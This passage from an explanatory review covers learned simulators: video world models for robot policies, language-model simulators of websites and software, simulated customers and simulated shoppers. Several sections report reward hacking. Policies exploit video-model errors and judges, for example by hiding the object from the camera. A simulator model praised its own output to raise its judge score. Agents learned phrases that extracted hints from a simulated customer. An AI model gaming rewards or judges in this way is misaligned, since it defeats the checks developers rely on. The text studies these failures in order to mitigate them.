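Testing more policies gives a more reliable estimate of how well simulated results match real ones. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 policies, each in 20 real trials and 50 simulated trials, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.877 between the real and simulated results. This figure isn't comparable with RoboWorld's higher one because the policies, tasks and scoring differ. Some of the disagreement between real and simulated results also comes from chance variation in the real trials. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over 20 trials has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

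Real trials therefore also have trouble distinguishing policies that perform similarly. Measuring the difference between two such policies to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 770 independent trials of each. The method from Badithela and colleagues, which corrects many simulated trials with a few real ones, can reduce that number, but only if real and simulated results agree trial by trial. A high correlation between real and simulated average scores across eight policies doesn't show that individual trials agree.

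### Good rankings with bad scores

A developer can choose between policies if the simulator ranks them correctly, but deciding whether a robot is ready for use requires an accurate estimate of its success rate, or at least one that isn't too high.

The video model that *PrimeSim* used as a baseline shows that a simulator can meet one of these needs without meeting another. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with the reference scores, but it ranked the best policy behind its two closest rivals. Choosing either rival would have lowered the true success rate by at most 6 percentage points. But the baseline also scored all three policies below 70 per cent, so a developer who required a simulated success rate of 75 per cent would have rejected them all.

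Other video models make the opposite error, showing success where the real robot would fail. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training data. Most robot recordings are demonstrations by skilled operators, so the gripper closes and the object rises in nearly all of them. A model trained on these recordings may show the object rising even when the gripper has missed it.

To measure the problem, Li and colleagues took 240 episodes in which four policies attempted three two-handed tasks, succeeding in 96 and failing in 144. Two video models received each episode's starting picture and complete recorded movements, then generated a video of what would happen. People judged the videos without knowing which model or policy had produced them.

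| Video model | Failures shown as successes | Successes shown as failures | Net error in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 26 of 144 | 13 of 96 | +5.4 points |
| DreamTrue | 12 of 144 | 11 of 96 | +0.4 points |

The overall success rate DreamTrue predicted was almost exactly right, even though it got 23 individual episodes wrong, because wrongly predicted successes and wrongly predicted failures nearly cancelled. This is fine for estimating an average over these episodes, but the errors would no longer nearly cancel with a different mix of successes and failures.

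Ctrl-World erred mostly by overrating weak policies. Li and colleagues fitted a straight line to its results, which gives a score of about 9 per cent for a policy that always fails but is almost exactly right at the top of the scale. *PrimeSim*'s baseline was most accurate for weaker policies and underrated strong ones. Both errors make policies look more alike than they are, and a developer needs real results to know whether to lower the scores of weak policies or raise those of strong ones.

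The test also fixed the movements in advance, which made it easier in one respect than the usual loop, where a wrong frame can lead the policy to make a different movement. For example, if the generated video shows an object rising after a missed grasp, the policy will carry on as if the robot were holding the object.

These studies also differ in what they used as the truth:

| Study | Reference | Policies | Pearson correlation |
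|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | Real robots | 8 | Described as strong |
| Jeon and colleagues | Real robots (RoboArena) | 8 | 0.989 |
| Yin and colleagues | Real robots | 18 | 0.877 |
| *PrimeSim* | LIBERO simulator | 8 | 0.99 |
| Li and colleagues | RoboTwin 2.0 simulator | 4, in 24 combinations with tasks and settings | 0.964 |

Using another simulator as the reference gives exact control over the starting conditions and a reliable record of where each object ended up. It also removes many of the difficulties of working with real robots, such as worn parts and imprecise cameras. *PrimeSim* describes its usefulness for simulating physical robots as an open question.

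### Teaching the model what failure looks like

If training on successful demonstrations makes a video model invent successes, training on recorded failures should help. Yin and colleagues collected such recordings by letting a robot play unsupervised. A vision-language model proposed tasks based on what was on the table, such as pushing an object forward or stacking it, and a robot policy attempted them. The team varied the wording of the tasks because unfamiliar phrases made the policy behave unexpectedly, and the robot missed, bumped and dropped things. Limits on the arm's motion kept it safe. When an object drifted towards the edge of the robot's reach, the system had the robot bring it back. The system could run for up to eight hours without anyone present, and the team collected 30 hours of play.

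One study compared video models trained on six hours of robot play with models trained on six hours of human demonstrations. It used a standard measure of the visual difference between generated and real video, where lower is better. For missed grasps, the score was 0.066 with play data and 0.080 with demonstrations. For successful grasps, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.082 and 0.084. This fits the explanation that play data helps by supplying examples of failure, since demonstrations already contain plenty of successes.

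Variety in the training data wasn't enough by itself. The team also had people operate the robot and play freely with the objects, and the video model trained on those recordings was the worst at predicting policies' success rates. Its videos were often blurry. Yin and colleagues suggest that the human play didn't resemble what the policies do.

Li and colleagues tried to correct the video model without new robot recordings. They altered recorded movements so that the arm ended up somewhere else, often missing the object. No real video of these altered movements exists for comparison, but people can spot faults such as a floating object. Annotators marked these faults in tens of thousands of videos, and a vision-language model learned to detect them. The team then used the vision-language model's scores to train the video model.

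In tests on 160 altered movements, people found faulty interactions in 48 per cent of videos before this training and 6 per cent afterwards. The videos became much more plausible, but a plausible video can still be wrong. If the gripper only just catches the edge of a cup, a successful lift and a slip both look natural, and an annotator can't tell which would really happen.

### Training a policy in generated video

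Policies trained in a simulator can learn its mistakes. This could not happen in any of the tests so far, because the policies had finished training before they entered the simulator.

Yin and colleagues trained policies for two tasks inside their play-trained model. They began with a policy that had learned from fewer than ten demonstrations. This policy refines random numbers into a movement, so they left it unchanged and trained a small network to choose the numbers. Another network, trained on a few demonstrations, estimated how far along the task was, and each increase in estimated progress earned a reward. Training inside the model raised success on the real robot by up to 65 per cent. The policy also worked better from unfamiliar starting positions and learned to recover from mistakes, for example by scooping up an object.

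Repeating the training in a video model fitted to human demonstrations produced smaller gains and became unstable, because the policy started to "hack" the model, and its real success rate fell. An invented success leads to model exploitation when the policy trains on it. If the gripper misses but the video shows the object rising, the policy is rewarded for missing. In a test, the same error would only inflate the policy's score.

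*PrimeSim* also reports a training experiment that uses LIBERO in place of the real world. After 200 training steps in the video model, a policy's success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7 to 73.2 per cent, while the video model's own estimate rose from 60.1 to 71.9 per cent. This is good evidence that the policy wasn't exploiting errors in the model, but the run was deliberately short, and longer training would give the policy more opportunities to do so.

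People can also record demonstrations inside a video model. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) had operators control a robot in generated video, using a keyboard or a simple control device. Policies that imitated these demonstrations did about as well on real robots as policies trained on the same amount of real data. This held for every mixture of the two kinds of data, from all real to all simulated.

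This approach is less likely to exploit the simulator's errors. An operator is trying to do the task sensibly and has no reason to repeat a strange movement because it makes an object jump. The operator can still be misled, for example by a grip that holds in the video but would slip in reality. The drawback is that every demonstration takes a person's time.

### When the judge is wrong

A policy can exploit the judge even if every frame of the video is accurate. Suppose the gripper stops between the camera and the bowl, hiding a block that is still on the table. The judge may score the block as in the bowl, and if that earns a reward, the policy will learn to obstruct the camera's view.

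A policy may need to do very little to pass *PrimeSim*'s automatic judge, which examines each frame separately and counts the whole episode as a success if any frame looks successful. If the judge wrongly approved one frame in 1,000, independently, a failed episode of 200 frames would have an 18 per cent chance of passing. In practice neighbouring frames look alike, so the errors would cluster around particular poses. Clustered errors are worse for training than independent ones, because a policy can learn to reach the poses that the judge wrongly approves.

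RoboWorld's judge makes this harder because it is instructed to check that success lasts across neighbouring frames. But it scores the two halves of each rollout separately and keeps the higher score, so a robot could put a cup on a plate in the first half, knock it off in the second and still get full marks. The partial credit would also cause problems in training, because a policy that makes the video break down on contact gets 3 or 4 points, while one that approaches the object and stops gets 2. Jeon and colleagues use the scores only to test finished policies, which have had no chance to learn to exploit them.

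Running the policy on a real robot won't necessarily reveal such a fault. If the same judge scores the run using the same camera, the hidden block will cause the same error. The real-robot test needs a different way of measuring success, such as a person looking at the table. In *PrimeSim*'s experiment, LIBERO checked the objects' true positions, so the rise to 73.2 per cent can't come from exploiting the image judge's errors.

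The two kinds of error also need different fixes. More robot recordings can teach a video model that an object stays on the table when the robot misses it, but they won't help a judge that can't see the object. Developers need another camera, better labels or a stricter definition of success to correct the judge's errors.

### Repairing the simulator with real trials

Developers working with the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, repaired a video model after a policy learned to exploit an error in it. In the generated video, a box jumped into the robot's hand. The developers ran the exploiting policy on the real robot and used the new data to correct the model. Over seven rounds, they added 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5 hours.

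Deliberately running a bad policy is useful because it collects data on the situations where the model is wrong. Ordinary demonstrations would rarely include these situations, since skilled operators don't wait for a box to jump by itself. The exploiting policy produces many examples of the movement whose result the simulator predicted wrongly, each with its true result. The extra data was modest, about 27 per cent of the original amount.

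One round also wasn't enough, which is unsurprising because fixing one fault leaves the others in place, and further training can lead the policy to the next one. Nearly any imperfect simulator ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, so developers can't expect to remove every fault, but they can aim for a model in which the policies that training finds also work on the robot.

This is the Dyna loop from the opening section, with a video model in place of a table of transitions. It works only when real results come quickly and failures are harmless. Seven rounds produced an average of 38 minutes of data each, and people can see within seconds whether a robot is holding a box. A robot that fails to pick up a box does no harm, but it would be irresponsible to test a policy that exploits its simulator's errors on a real car or patient.

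Seven such rounds would take the discount company 630 days. The fault would also be harder for the company to notice. Anyone watching the G1 video can tell that a jumping box is an error, but a simulated subscriber who stays because of a discount looks just like a real one.

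## Software agents: simulated websites and simulated users

Most actions on a computer, like robot trials, take seconds, yet developers who train software agents still run short of real experience. An agent that practises on a live shopping site can place real orders, and nobody can reset the site to let it retry the same purchase. If the agent's job is to help someone, every practice conversation also takes a person's time. Developers therefore use language models to imitate both the computer the agent operates and the person it talks to.

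### DreamGym: practising on imagined web pages

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, built DreamGym, which replaces the website with an 8-billion-parameter language model. Suppose the agent has to buy a blue kettle for under $40 and clicks on a search result. The model writes out its reasoning about what the click should do, then produces the resulting page and a reward, which is 1 if the agent has just completed the task and 0 otherwise. The page is a short list of text and buttons, so the model doesn't have to predict the code and layout of a real page.

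The model learned to do this from recorded steps in real environments. For each step, another language model had added an explanation of why the action led to that result.

The model predicts each page using the task, the session so far and a few similar steps from a store of examples. The store starts with real recordings and grows as the agent generates simulated sessions. These sessions keep the examples relevant to what the agent currently does, but a wrongly predicted page in the store could cause errors in later predictions.

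The same model invents new tasks by varying existing ones. It starts from tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, which Chen and colleagues identify by the variance of the reward over $n$ attempts:

$$V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Since every reward is 0 or 1, $V$ equals the success rate times the failure rate. With eight attempts, $V$ is 0.25 for four successes, 0.11 for one success and 0 for none or eight. GRPO, one of the two training algorithms in the study, learns by comparing each attempt's reward with the average for the same task, so it learns nothing from a task with a variance of 0.

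Chen and colleagues trained three small language models as agents, using each of two algorithms, and tested them in three environments. WebShop is a mock online shop, ALFWorld is a simulated home with household tasks, and WebArena-Lite has working copies of several kinds of website. These environments are themselves test programs, so "real" here means the original program and not the live web. The table averages the success rates over the six combinations of agent and algorithm:

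| Training | New steps in the real environment | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment only | 80,000 | 64.2 | 69.5 | 6.4 |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 11.8 |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 70.2 | 70.9 | 12.2 |

On WebShop and ALFWorld, agents trained only in DreamGym did slightly worse than agents trained for 80,000 steps in the real environments. With 5,000 real steps added afterwards, they did better than agents trained only in the real environments in 9 of 12 cases. Sherry Yang recommends this mix of simulated and real practice.

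DreamGym's largest relative gain came on WebArena-Lite, where real practice hardly worked. That environment is slow and hard to reset, and the agents rarely earned a reward. But even the best DreamGym agent there completed only 14.5 per cent of tasks. (The paper's text refers to success rates above 30 per cent, which its own results table doesn't support.)

The zero in the table counts only the agent's own practice. The simulator still needed thousands of recorded steps from the same environments. Developers could instead train an agent to imitate such recordings, which is simpler and sometimes works better. Agents that imitated 20,000 recorded steps averaged 33.3 per cent on WebShop, far below DreamGym, but 67.2 per cent on ALFWorld, above DreamGym.

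Removing any of DreamGym's main parts lowered performance. In one set of tests, the success rate on WebShop fell from 63.9 per cent to 59.2 without the stored examples, 57.3 without the new tasks and 55.8 without the written reasoning.

Because one model supplies the tasks, the pages and the rewards, the same mistake can appear in all three. If it wrongly simulates a shop as letting customers combine two coupons, it can generate a task that requires this, show the discount and reward the agent for getting it. Nothing in the simulated training would expose the error, but the real shop would refuse the combination as soon as an agent tried it.

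### Qwen-AgentWorld: one model for seven kinds of software

DreamGym trains a simulator for one environment at a time. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a single model that covers seven: web search, command-line terminals, programming projects, Android phones, web browsers, desktop computers, and the tools that agents call through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. The model represents them all as text, including the phone and desktop screens.

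The team collected more than 10 million recorded sessions and trained the model in three stages. In the first, the model learned to predict what the software would return after each action. This stage also included texts on subjects such as law and medicine, since predicting the response of a hospital's records system requires some medical knowledge. In the second, the model learned to reason before predicting, using 7,094 selected examples. The third used reinforcement learning, with nine tenths of the reward from a language-model judge and one tenth from programs that checked for exact answers. The programs helped because the model had begun to get higher scores from the judge by adding praise for its own output.

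The team tested the simulator's accuracy on 2,170 steps from sessions in which strong agents had used real software. The simulator predicted the result of each step, and a judge compared the prediction with the real result. File contents had to match exactly, but time stamps only had to be plausible. The larger version of the model, with 397 billion parameters, scored 58.7 out of 100, just above OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The larger version scored 68.5 on programming but only 37.8 on web search, where results depend on facts that a model may not have learned.

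A more accurate simulator also produced a better agent. The team generated 4,000 practice environments for OpenClaw, an assistant that handles tasks such as email and scheduling, and trained the same agent separately in two simulators. Training with Qwen-AgentWorld raised its scores on two tests from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. Training with Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model that scored 50.8 for simulation accuracy, left them almost unchanged, at 66.7 and 47.8. Two simulators are too few to establish a general relationship, but these results showed no sign of the objective mismatch seen in fusion.

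### How simulated practice beat a live search engine

In one experiment, an agent trained with a simulated search engine did better than an agent trained with a real search engine. Both were tested on WideSearch, in which agents fill in tables with facts from the real web. The score combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct and the share of the required entries it found. Training for 60 steps raised the score from 34.0 to 50.3 with the simulator and to 45.6 with the live search engine.

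Both agents started from the same 35-billion-parameter model and were compared over the same number of training steps. Both were tested on the real web, so the advantage of training in the simulator can't come from answers that were right only in simulation. But the training material differed. The agent trained in simulation searched 1,000 fictional worlds, each built around a database of 300 to 500 invented facts, such as a ranking of phones sold in 2029. Its questions had no answers on the real web, so the other agent must have trained on different ones.

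The search results differed too. The team told the simulator to write summaries that hinted at an answer without giving it, so that the agent had to open the full page. The agent that practiced with the simulator opened more pages as a result, 4.0 per task instead of 2.5. The agent with the live search engine often found what it needed in the summaries and cut back to 1.5. Opening pages helps with filling in large tables, so the simulated practice happened to suit the test better.

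The experiment therefore compares an ordinary search engine with a deliberately unhelpful one, and doesn't show that a simulated search engine is better than a real one. A developer could test this by hiding part of each summary that the live search engine returns and training a third agent on the results. If that agent also reached 50, the improvement would be due to hiding part of the summaries. The agent trained on the real search engine might also have caught up after more than 60 steps.

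A controllable simulator should still help. It lets developers make rare difficulties occur often, whereas an agent on the live web has to wait for them. Developers can also use fictional facts, so that the agent has to learn to search and can't earn a reward by answering from memory. And because they wrote the database, they know the correct answer to every question.

A related experiment trained an agent in the same simulator with and without instructions to produce server errors, split results over several pages or leave out part of an answer. On MCPMark, a set of 127 tasks with real tools, the agent scored 21.5 per cent before training, 24.6 after ordinary simulated practice and 33.8 after practice with the instructions. On another test, the scores were 32.4, 31.5 and 36.1. The team thinks ordinary practice did not help much because the simulator lacked the information to respond faithfully.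 The instructions also told the simulator what each response should contain, so the gain may come partly from better information and partly from harder practice.

*WebWorld* trained a simulator on over a million real browsing sessions, and an agent trained on sessions the simulator generated improved by 9.2 per cent on WebArena. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes another system, Simia-RL, in which training on simulated software produced better results on office tasks than training on real software, perhaps because the simulated software responded more consistently. The survey also warns of "hallucination drift", in which an agent explores situations missing from the simulator's training data and the simulator's responses stop resembling those of any real software.

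These simulators mostly save the work of setting up and resetting software, since the software responds quickly. Simulation saves more time for research agents, whose actions can be long experiments. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) replaces those experiments with a language model's predictions of their results. It acknowledges that the predictions can be wrong, and checking one requires running the experiment.

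### Simulated customers are too easy to serve

Many agents also have to deal with people, who may leave things out, change their minds or lose patience. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer. The model receives a description of a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight, and then chats with the agent.

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to act as users in 165 airline and retail tasks, with three conversations per task, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout, so differences in its results came from the users.

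In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and a postcode. A human playing the customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and mentioned that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the human took eight.

About 29 per cent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used polite words in 49 per cent of its messages, while people used them in 15 per cent. When something went wrong, people were more likely to blame the agent, whereas the simulated users tended to suggest another approach.

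These habits make the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people but up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users, and it scored higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. A developer relying on the simulator that produced the highest rate would expect the agent to fail 22 per cent of tasks, but it failed 36 per cent with people.

Four models that other researchers had trained to behave like people or users gave the agent lower scores than people did. Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models struggled to follow the task descriptions. Better general models don't reliably make better simulated users. *OdysSim* (2026), which uses the same comparison with people, finds that some models heavily trained as assistants, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4, are among the least realistic users. Their helpful, agreeable manner is unlike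 that of real customers.

A simulated user can also give roughly the right success rate even when it doesn't write like a person. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks into five levels of difficulty and measured how far the agent's success rate with each simulated user was from its success rate with people. The average difference for GPT-4o was 9.6 percentage points, close to the 8.1 points between different groups of people. Yet GPT-4o's writing style was among the least human. It could estimate this agent's success rate fairly well, but another agent trained with it could still learn to expect long, polite messages.

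Asking the simulator to act more naturally didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The model became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The simulated users' ratings were also a poor guide to people's ratings of the service. GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings than people did for human-likeness, higher ratings for willingness to use it again, and slightly lower ratings for task success. τ-bench's own check, which compares the final database with the expected one, could not replace asking people either. Participants thought the agent had succeeded in 71 per cent of the conversations that failed this check, and thought it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33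 per cent of those that passed.

The participants were role-playing, so a customer who had really lost money might be even less patient. The study also tested only one agent with people, so it shows that simulated users exaggerate that agent's success, but not whether they would rank several agents incorrectly.

### What an assistant learns from a simulated user

An assistant trained with unrealistic simulated users may learn the wrong habits. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, while keeping the training algorithm, judges and scoring rules the same.

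All the main simulated users were built from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One version was only told to act as a person with a certain goal. Another was trained to write like a user from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In the final test, 283 people worked on a piece of writing, such as a blog post, with two assistants at once, choosing the better reply at each turn for at least five turns.

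| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the user trained on real conversations | Preferred by people over the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the user based on real conversations | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's simulated score by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the original. The role-playing user also gave the two trained assistants almost the same score, although people preferred the one trained on real conversations 57.3 per cent of the time. The simulator based on real conversations scored them about 10 points apart.

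Suh and colleagues recommend this kind of cross-check, in which a developer tests an assistant with a simulated user that wasn't used to train it. It is much cheaper than a study with people and would have exposed the problem here. But the assistant trained with the role-playing user still gained 12 points in the cross-check, so a developer who looked only at that gain would have expected people to notice an improvement.

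Suh and colleagues made the role-playing user more realistic by starting its conversations with real opening messages, then giving it varied personalities, which helped somewhat. On WildBench, a set of real requests with a checklist for each, the assistant met 53.6 per cent of the requirements after training with the simplest version, 57.7 per cent with the most elaborate, and 61.5 per cent with the simulator trained on real conversations. WildBench takes its requests from the same source as that simulator's training data, which may give the simulator an advantage, so the study with people is stronger evidence.

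Using a larger model to role-play the user made no significant difference. The simulator based on real conversations did improve with size, and its largest version raised the WildBench result to 64.8 per cent. A larger model can apparently learn more about how users behave from real conversations, but simply asking it to act like a user doesn't give the same benefit.

An assistant can also exploit a simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents that learned which phrases would get extra hints from the language model playing the customer. One agent trained with the customer model's temperature set to 0.1, which made its replies almost fully predictable. Another trained with it set to 1.0, which made the replies vary more. The first agent earned higher rewards in training but got worse on a separate customer-service test, while the second did not decline. Ha and Schmidhuber also used more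 randomness to keep their Doom agent from exploiting its simulator. The customer in *LOGIGEN*'s test was a language model too, so the result doesn't show how either agent would do with people.

Role-playing users can still be good enough for a narrow purpose. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask questions before it generates a picture. They took detailed descriptions of photographs and removed up to 15 details from each. The assistant saw the shortened description and could question a simulated user who had the full one. Its reward was the share of the removed details that its final description recovered.

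Training raised this share from 27.7 to 78.2 per cent. When the assistant couldn't ask questions, training made no significant difference, so it had learned to ask better questions, not just to guess better. The trained assistant then worked with 76 people, who each tried to recreate six photographs. It produced significantly closer pictures than the original assistant, with fewer questions and in less time.

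The simulated user in that study had a much simpler task than the one in Suh and colleagues' study. It only had to answer factual questions from a text, not have realistic moods or opinions about the result. The reward depended on details the researchers already knew. Adding one human trait, impatience, didn't help. The assistant trained with users who might stop answering did slightly worse with such users than the assistant trained with patient ones.

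### Checking a web page and checking a person

A developer can usually check a simulated web page by taking the same action on the real site and comparing the results. The check takes seconds and often gives a definite answer, such as whether a button leads to the checkout. Search results change from day to day, but the developer can still look at today's. If the real action would spend money or delete something, the developer can often use a test copy of the site instead.

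A simulated user's reply can't be checked against a single correct one. Two customers with the same problem will write different things, and a customer who has already seen the agent's answer can't react to it afresh. Zhou and colleagues therefore compare the habits of whole groups. Even groups of people scored only 92.7 out of 100 when compared with each other, and the best simulated user scored 76.0.

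Researchers are now training simulators on these comparisons. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) uses a second model to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones, and rewards the simulator when the second model classifies its conversations as real. If the second model is never updated, the simulator learns to exploit its weaknesses and becomes easier to recognise as artificial. Retraining the second model as the simulator trains prevents this, but conversations produced by the resulting simulator, UserLM-2.0, still fall well short of real ones.

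A simulated user can also write like a real one without being satisfied by the same replies. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tries to address this by training a simulated user to rate every reply as real people would. Testing these ratings requires collecting more ratings from people, and doing so again when the assistant changes, because the old ones refer to replies it no longer gives.

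Tests with people are too slow to run after every change. Suh and colleagues collected at least 450 choices for each pair of assistants, enough to measure the preference to within about 4 percentage points. Measuring it to within 2 points would take around 2,400 independent choices. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then giving people a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

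A developer could also use the results from people to correct the simulated success rate, as Badithela and colleagues do for robots, provided that the simulated and human results agree task by task. Three conversations per task are too few to measure that agreement well for any one task, so the developer would need to test it across the whole set of tasks before relying on the correction.

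## Shoppers and survey respondents: predicting what people will do

The simulated users in the previous section helped developers train and test assistants. Online shops and survey researchers simulate people to predict what real people will do, such as what they will buy or how they will answer a question.

### Virtual Taobao

Taobao is one of the largest online retail platforms. When a customer searches, its search engine ranks the matching products and shows a page of them. The customer then buys something, turns to the next page or leaves. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to train a ranking policy for this search engine. Reinforcement learning takes far more trial and error than is practical on the live site, so they built a simulated Taobao from customer records and trained the policy there.

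The records, about 400 million in all, came from a policy that chose its ranking settings at random for some real customers. Choosing at random prevents confounding, in which a hidden cause, such as the widget shop's festival, makes an action look more effective than it is.

Shi and colleagues first generated customers, each with a set of features and a search request. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces artificial customers and a second classifies customers as real or artificial. The first is trained to produce customers that the second will classify as real. On its own, this method produced mainly the most common kinds of customer, so they added a reward for variety and a penalty for departing from the real mix of customer types.

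The second step was to learn how customers respond to what they see. In adversarial imitation, a simulated customer and a simulated search engine interact, and another network compares their sessions with real ones. The customer and search engine both receive more reward when their sessions are harder to tell from real ones. Shi and colleagues trained the two together because a simulated customer trained with only one fixed search engine might respond unrealistically to a new one.

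They compared this with a simulator that learned to copy each recorded response. With each method, they built one simulator from a day's records and three more from records collected a day, a week and a month later. They trained a ranking policy in the first and scored it in the other three. The policy from the copying simulator lost its advantage faster, and after a month it did worse than random rankings. But each policy was scored only in simulators built by the same method as the one it was trained in, so the scores don't show how either would have performed on the real site.

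A powerful learning algorithm could still exploit the finished simulator, which was most realistic for policies similar to the one that produced the records. Most of the recorded actions were small, in the sense that the list of numbers setting the ranking had a small overall length. Shi and colleagues therefore reduced the reward for larger actions:

$$r'(s,a)=\frac{r(s,a)}{1+\rho\,\max\{\lVert a\rVert-\mu,\,0\}}$$

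Here $r$ is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise, $\lVert a\rVert$ is the length of the action, $\mu$ is the length at which the penalty starts, and $\rho$ sets its strength. With the paper's values of $\mu=0.01$ and $\rho=1$, a purchase after an action of length 0.51 counts as 1/1.5, or 0.67. This length penalty is similar to the uncertainty penalty but cruder, since it assumes that large actions are the unfamiliar ones. On the real site, policies trained with the length penalty always led to more sales than policies trained without it.

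For the final test, Shi and colleagues could run only two policies on Taobao at a time, so they compared the simulator-trained policy with two baselines in turn. They had fitted both baselines directly to the records by supervised learning. One imitated the actions that had come before purchases, and the other also learned to avoid actions that hadn't led to a purchase. Customers bought something on 10.1 per cent of pages under the simulator-trained policy, against 9.6 and 9.8 per cent under the baselines, and its revenue was more than 2 per cent higher. The simulator didn't predict prices or the number of customers, so only the live test could measure revenue.

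The baselines were fairly weak. The recorded actions were random, so many purchases followed mediocre actions. A policy that averages over all of these actions moves only part of the way towards the best one. Training in the simulator beat this kind of imitation, but the result doesn't show that it beat Taobao's usual search engine.

### A/B tests as the slow outcome

The final comparison on Taobao was an A/B test, in which a company assigns each visitor at random to one of two versions of a page or policy. Since the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, a large enough difference in their behaviour can be attributed to the version.

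These tests are slow because most changes have small effects. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ in click rates at the usual level of significance, a company needs roughly

$$n=\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

visitors per version, where $p$ is the click rate. Detecting a rise from 5.0 to 5.1 per cent takes about 760,000 visitors per version. A site with 100,000 visitors a day would need just over two weeks, and an effect half as large would need four times as long. The discount company would also have to wait 90 days after the last subscriber joined the test. Meanwhile, half of the visitors may be getting a worse version.

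A simulator that predicted the results of A/B tests would let a company try dozens of ideas in simulation and test only the best few on live traffic. Old A/B tests are a good way to check such a simulator, because they record what happened when the company deliberately changed something.

### UserArena: replaying a real test

Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) made this check on simulated shoppers in *USERARENA*. They used 64,729 recorded sessions from 11,010 users of a large Asian shopping platform and rebuilt the pages those users saw. A language model plays a shopper with a given history and can take 13 kinds of action, such as scrolling, opening a product page, adding a product to the cart or buying it.

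The platform had already compared two ranking policies in a live A/B test. Zhao and colleagues ran the same two policies on 10,000 simulated shoppers, 5,000 for each, and measured clicks per product shown. They then calculated how much of the real effect each simulator reproduced:

$$\text{effect ratio}=\frac{\hat c_{\text{new}}-\hat c_{\text{old}}}{c_{\text{new}}-c_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $c$ is the real click rate under each policy and $\hat c$ is the simulated rate. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and a ratio of 0 means the simulated shoppers clicked equally often under both policies.

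The table also gives two results from ordinary recorded sessions. The first is a score from 0 to 1 for predicting what kind of action a real user takes next. The second is the error in the overall click rate when the simulator runs freely. This part of the study measured click rate per action on the product feed.

| Simulator | Next-action score | Error in click rate | Effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
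| OPTD | 0.418 | 0.3 points | 0.713 |
| STA | 0.403 | 10.8 points | 0.297 |
| Customer-R1 | 0.411 | 2.3 points | 0.191 |
| Shop-R1 | 0.342 | 2.8 points | 0.162 |
| AlignUSER | 0.328 | 10.5 points | 0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, untrained | – | – | 0.004 |
| GPT-6-Sol | – | – | 1.576 |
| GPT-6-Luna | – | – | 2.154 |

The first five are versions of the same small model, Qwen3.5-2B, trained on shopping data in different ways. OPTD, Zhao and colleagues' own method, trains the simulator to match the predictions of a second copy of the model. Only the second copy is given a summary of what the shopper wanted over the whole session. OPTD reproduced 71 per cent of the real effect, while the others reproduced between 2 and 30 per cent.

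The two general-purpose models from OpenAI instead overestimated the effect, by 58 and 115 per cent. GPT-6-Sol was still closer to the true effect than every simulator except OPTD, even though it had not been trained on this platform's shoppers.

### Realistic clicks and the wrong difference

Customer-R1 predicted the next action almost as well as OPTD, but it reproduced only about a quarter as much of the effect. STA came closer to the real effect than Customer-R1 did, even though its error in the overall click rate was nearly five times as large.

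Suppose real shoppers click on 5.0 per cent of products under the old policy and 5.5 per cent under the new one. A simulator that always gives 5.25 per cent is off by only a quarter of a point under each policy, but it predicts no difference between them. A simulator that gives 8.0 and 8.5 per cent is three points too high under each policy, but it gets the difference exactly right. Errors that are the same under both policies cancel, so the estimated difference is wrong only if the simulator's errors change with the policy.

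A simulator can score well at predicting the next action in a recorded session by learning the user's habits and largely ignoring what is on the page. Someone who usually scrolls past ten products before opening one will probably do so again, whatever the products are. But a new ranking policy changes only the page, so such a simulator will predict almost no effect. A good score on recorded sessions therefore doesn't show that a simulator can predict the effect of a new policy. Those sessions also contain only the products that the old rankings showed.

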